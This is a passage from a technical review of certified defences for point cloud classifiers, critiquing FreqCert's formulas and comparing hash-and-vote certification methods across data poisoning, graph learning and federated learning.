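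As printed, the formula for the margins gives the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues describe. It uses the distance from a point's dominant frequency to the nearest band centre. The centres are at 2, 6, 10 and so on, so the margin is 0 at frequency 2, in the middle of a band, and reaches its maximum of 2 at frequency 4, on the border between two bands. A quarter of all frequencies have a margin of 0. Since each point appears in four sub-clouds on average, p is at most 3, and the radius uses at most the four smallest margins. The radius is therefore 0 for any cloud with four points at band centres. That probably includes nearly every cloud of 1,024 points, so the published curves must come from a different calculation.

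The constant in front is wrong too. The first part of the proof allows one point to move by gΔλ/(4√K). Combining this limit for p + 1 points gives

R = (Δλ / (4√K)) · √(g₁² + … + g²ₚ₊₁)

The published radius is larger by a factor of K/2, or 64. If the experiments used the published constant, correcting it would reduce the reported limit of 0.12 to about 0.002.

The vote count has another mistake. FreqCert allows up to 15 of the 32 votes to change, whatever the original result. If the vote was 17 to 15, two changed votes can reverse it. Allowing 15 changes is safe only if at least 31 of the 32 sub-clouds originally agreed. PointCert requires the vote gap to be at least twice the number of altered sub-clouds, and the same condition would correct this mistake.

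### FreqCert under attack

These errors do not affect the accuracy that Zhou and colleagues measured under attack. They compared FreqCert with DUP-Net, the outlier-removal defence, using two attacks at a total length of 1.25, about ten times the largest reported certificate. PGD repeatedly moves the points in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and AdvPC is designed to produce altered point clouds that other networks also misclassify.

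| Network | Attack | FreqCert | DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | PGD | 78.9% | 74.8% |
| PointNet | AdvPC | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| DGCNN | PGD | 74.8% | 68.6% |
| DGCNN | AdvPC | 71.7% | 67.0% |
| CurveNet | PGD | 70.5% | 69.2% |
| CurveNet | AdvPC | 73.3% | 68.4% |

FreqCert did better in all six tests, by 0.5 to 6.2 percentage points. However, Zhou and colleagues do not describe an attack designed against its frequency grouping, and DUP-Net looked strong until researchers designed an attack against it. An attacker could try to move points just enough to change many dominant frequencies at once.

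The paper does not make clear which version of ScanObjectNN it used. The main text names the hardest version, but the appendix labels the results as the objects-only version, which is much easier to classify. The stated split does not resolve this, because its 2,048 training and 881 test clouds add up to 2,929, more than the 2,902 objects the paper says the data set contains.

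## The same construction in data poisoning, graphs and federated learning

PointCert's method of hashing, splitting and voting had already appeared in 2020 as a defence against data poisoning. Later work on poisoning changed how the groups overlap and how the votes count, and other researchers applied the method to graphs and federated learning. Some of these changes would also work for point clouds. The point cloud figures below are calculations from the published theorems, not measurements.

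### Deep Partition Aggregation

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), by Levine and Feizi, defends against data poisoning, in which the attacker changes training examples. It hashes the examples into k groups, trains a separate model on each group and classifies each new input by a vote among the models. Adding or deleting an example changes one group and therefore at most one vote, so the certificate has the same formula as PointCert's with τ = 1. Levine and Feizi describe DPA as a deterministic variant of randomized ablation, their earlier method for images.

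| | DPA | PointCert |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The training set | One cloud to be classified |
| What the hash sorts | Training examples | Points |
| Source of each vote | A model trained on one group | The same f, applied to one sub-cloud |
| Cost of an extra vote | Training another model | One more classification by f |
| Predictions one attack can affect | All later ones | One |

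An attacker must use the same poisoned training set against every prediction, and changes that flip one prediction may leave another intact. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore computes how many predictions a single poisoned training set could change. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) compares certifying test images separately and jointly for DPA on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With one changed training example, the guaranteed accuracy was 67.85% when images were certified separately and 68.79% when they were certified jointly. PointCert cannot gain from joint certification, because an attacker can alter each point cloud differently.

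Levine and Feizi's results show how much a vote among classifiers can improve on the individual classifiers. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs.

| Data set | Groups | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
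| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |

With 3,000 groups on MNIST, the average model is wrong about half the time, but the vote is right for 93% of the images. PointCert also relies on the vote being more accurate than the individual predictions when f labels sparse sub-clouds.

The same theorem gives very different certificates on the two data sets because fifty digits are enough to train a useful model, while 1,000 photographs are not enough to train a good one. Neither result predicts PointCert's certified accuracy, because f does not have to learn from one small group of training examples.

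DPA also did better than methods that train on random subsets, which are the counterpart of PointGuard. According to Wang and colleagues, DPA certified more than 46% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 changes, compared with less than 40% for the random methods, whose guarantees also had an error rate of 0.1%. This doesn't settle how PointCert compares with PointGuard, because the random methods need a new model for every vote, while PointGuard can collect 10,000 votes from one model.

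### Finite Aggregation

PointCert's formula assumes that every altered sub-cloud had voted for the winner. An attacker can make this true by avoiding the sub-clouds that voted for other labels. Finite Aggregation, the method Wang and colleagues propose, makes those votes harder to avoid by tying each item to several votes at once:

1. A hash function sorts the items into kd small groups.
2. A fixed table sends each small group to d of kd larger groups, and each larger group receives d small ones. On average, a larger group holds 1/k of the items, as in DPA.
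3. A model trained on each larger group casts one vote.

The number d is called the spread. To compute the certificate, the program adds up the damage an attacker could do through each small group. Each of the group's d votes counts 2 if it went to the winner, 1 if it went to a third label and 0 if it went to the rival. The prediction is safe against t additions or deletions if, for every possible rival, the t largest totals add up to no more than the vote gap.

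With a spread of 32, the share of MNIST images certified against 300 changes rose from 77.12% to 80.17%. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, the share certified against 10 changes rose from 46.44% to 50.31%. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed. Small spreads achieved little; on CIFAR-10, a spread of 5 gave a larger certificate than DPA for only 1.49% of test images, compared with 37.92% for a spread of 32.

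For a cloud of 10,000 points with k = 400 and a spread of 4, the hash would create 1,600 groups of about six points. The table might assign group 5 to sub-clouds 5, 22, 235 and 906, and shift these numbers by one for group 6. Each of the 1,600 sub-clouds would then have about 25 points, so the classifier f trained for PointCert could label them without retraining. Each point would affect four votes.

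In the earlier example, the winner had 65% of the votes, its rival 22.5% and other labels 12.5%. With 1,600 votes, the counts are 1,040, 360 and 200, and the gap is 679. An added point lowers the gap by at most 8, so the prediction is safe against 84 added points but might not be against 85. Finite Aggregation improves on this only if the attacker runs out of small groups that can each lower the gap by the full 8. If the votes are independent, about 286 small groups have all four of their votes on the winner, and the attacker needs only 85. The certificate therefore stays at 84, although f requires four times as much computation.

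| Spread | Votes | Small groups that do full damage | Additions certified | Modifications certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (PointCert) | 400 | 260 | 84 | 42 |
| 4 | 1,600 | About 286 | 84 | 42 |
| 16 | 6,400 | About 6 | About 89 | About 44 |
| 32 | 12,800 | Almost certainly none | About 94 | About 47 |

At PointCert's reported speed, a spread of 32 would take up to 16 seconds per cloud and certify ten more additions. A spread of 4 can help when the winner has less than half the votes and the rest are scattered. If the winner has 45% of the votes and its strongest rival has 2%, the certificate would rise from 85 additions to about 88. The ceiling of 200 additions is the same for any spread, because corrupting any small group does the maximum damage when all the votes agree.

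Chen and colleagues propose hash bagging, which creates overlapping groups with several hash functions instead of a table. Each function splits the data separately, so each item joins one group per function. This lets the developer choose the number of groups and their size independently. Four hash functions with 400 groups each would also give 1,600 votes on sub-clouds of 25 points.

However, an attacker could then combine the groups freely. By trying random positions for each new point, the attacker could find 85 points that each land in four sub-clouds that voted for the winner and that no earlier added point had reached. Even the last point would take only about 27 tries. Finite Aggregation's table prevents this at larger spreads because it allows only one combination of sub-clouds per small group. For additions, hash bagging would mainly make the certificate depend less on how a single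 split happens to turn out.

### Run-Off Election

The run-off described earlier, in which every voter chooses between the two leading labels, would raise the example's certificate from 84 additions to 99 if no third label came close to the winner. Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) show in *Run-Off Election* how to check that condition by considering every way an attacker could change the result of a run-off among DPA's models.

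In the example, the winner beats its rival by 300 to 100 in the second round, so the attacker needs 100 additions to reverse that result. The attacker could instead eliminate the winner in the first round, which requires two labels to overtake it. Suppose the strongest third label has 20 first-round votes and a smaller index than the winner. The winner leads the other two labels by 170 and 240 votes, or 410 combined. Moving one vote from the winner to either label lowers one lead by 2 and the other by 1. Each addition therefore reduces the combined lead by 3, so eliminating the winner takes at least 137 additions.

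The third label could also replace the rival in the second round. Suppose 120 of the 400 sub-clouds score it above the winner, perhaps because a desk resembles both a table and a bench. With 80 well-placed points, an attacker could move 80 votes from the winner to the third label. The third label would then beat the rival by 100 votes to 90 in the first round, tie the run-off at 200 to 200, and win the tie. The certificate would therefore cover only 79 additions, compared with 84 for a simple vote, under which the winner would still lead by 180 to 100 after this attack.

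Despite such cases, adding the run-off to DPA raised certified accuracy on images at larger attack sizes, by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on a set of traffic signs. Accuracy without an attack sometimes fell slightly, because the run-off also uses the outputs of models whose top class was neither finalist.

Rezaei and colleagues also report an improvement of up to 27 points over Finite Aggregation, but most of it comes from training up to 32 models on each group and averaging their scores. On CIFAR-10, the run-off adds at most 3.7 points when combined with this averaging. A point cloud program could also let f be the average of several networks, since the proof allows any deterministic f.

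For PointCert, the run-off looks more promising than Finite Aggregation. It needs no further classifications, only access to f's scores for the 400 sub-clouds. The gain on point clouds depends on how often f confuses an object with more than one other class, which the image results don't measure.

### Graphs

Zhang and colleagues named graphs as a possible extension of PointCert. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies DPA's construction to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers connected by citations. The attacker may add or delete links, or change the labels of training nodes.

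Their theorem holds without assuming that the items are statistically independent. It requires only that an item's group not depend on other items the attacker can change. PointCert's proof makes no independence assumption either, which matters because the points of one object are closely related. Gosch and colleagues hash each link with MD5, using the features of the two nodes it joins. They add the hashes for both orders of the nodes, so the order has no effect.

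Simple splitting worked badly on sparse graphs. On Cora-ML, a citation graph with seven classes, splitting into 281 groups left an average of four labelled nodes in each. Even with 80 groups, the vote was only about 40% accurate, compared with 78.77% for a single network trained on the whole graph. When Gosch and colleagues split the links into more than 50 groups, almost no links remained within each group.

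They solved this by having each group generate additional labels and links from its own share of the data and from node features that the attacker cannot change. This typically restored accuracy to between 70% and 80%, and they report results with up to 800 groups. PointCert's completion network similarly fills in each sub-cloud separately. The graph method can gain more from generated data because each group must train its own model on very few labels.

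Gosch and colleagues also compare their certified accuracy with the ordinary accuracy of a network that ignores links. An attacker who changes only links cannot affect this network, so certifying a lower accuracy against such an attacker has no value. They judge the link certificates of an earlier method from 2025 worthless by this test.

If the attacker could change only the colours of a coloured point cloud, the program could hash the coordinates alone. A recoloured point would then stay in its group, so τ would be 1 instead of 2, and the certificate in the example would rise from 42 recoloured points to 84. Levine and Feizi use this idea to defend against attacks that change only training labels. But a classifier that ignores colour would withstand any number of recoloured points, so the certificate would be useful only where colour improves accuracy.

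### Federated learning

In federated learning, many devices, called clients, train a shared model by sending updates to a server without sharing their data. A malicious client can send harmful updates. FLCert, a defence from 2022, groups clients by hashing their identifiers, trains one model per group and combines the models' predictions by vote.

Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, tested FLCert with 100 clients that each had images from only two of ten classes. FLCert's hash put about five clients in each of 20 groups, so some groups had no examples of several classes. Their method, CARVY-FL, uses each client's first update to estimate what kind of data that client has, then tries to place one client of each kind in every group.

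On MNIST with 50 training images per client, the two methods were almost equally accurate without an attack, at 90.2% for CARVY-FL and 89.7% for FLCert. But CARVY-FL's certified accuracy stayed above 60% with up to nine malicious clients, compared with three for FLCert. Nine is close to the maximum, since 20 votes can never certify more than ten. When Nakada and colleagues instead grouped similar clients, accuracy without an attack was only 26.7%. The number of groups was the same in all three cases, so the difference came from which clients shared a group.

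This gain weakens the guarantee. CARVY-FL forms its groups by comparing clients' updates, so a malicious client can send a misleading first update and change the groups of honest clients. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may influence its own placement, but their certificate still counts only one altered group per malicious client. That count is correct only if the attacker cannot interfere until the groups are fixed. A PointCert program has the same flaw if it centres a cloud before hashing it.

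The result suggests a way to design the better hash functions that Zhang and colleagues propose as future work. A hash function could divide space into small fixed cells and assign them to sub-clouds in a repeating pattern, so that each sub-cloud's points are spread evenly over the object. Each point's sub-cloud would still depend only on that point's coordinates, so the proof would hold. MD5 already gives each sub-cloud a random sample of the whole object, so the gain would probably be smaller than in Nakada and colleagues' test, where some groups had no data for several classes.
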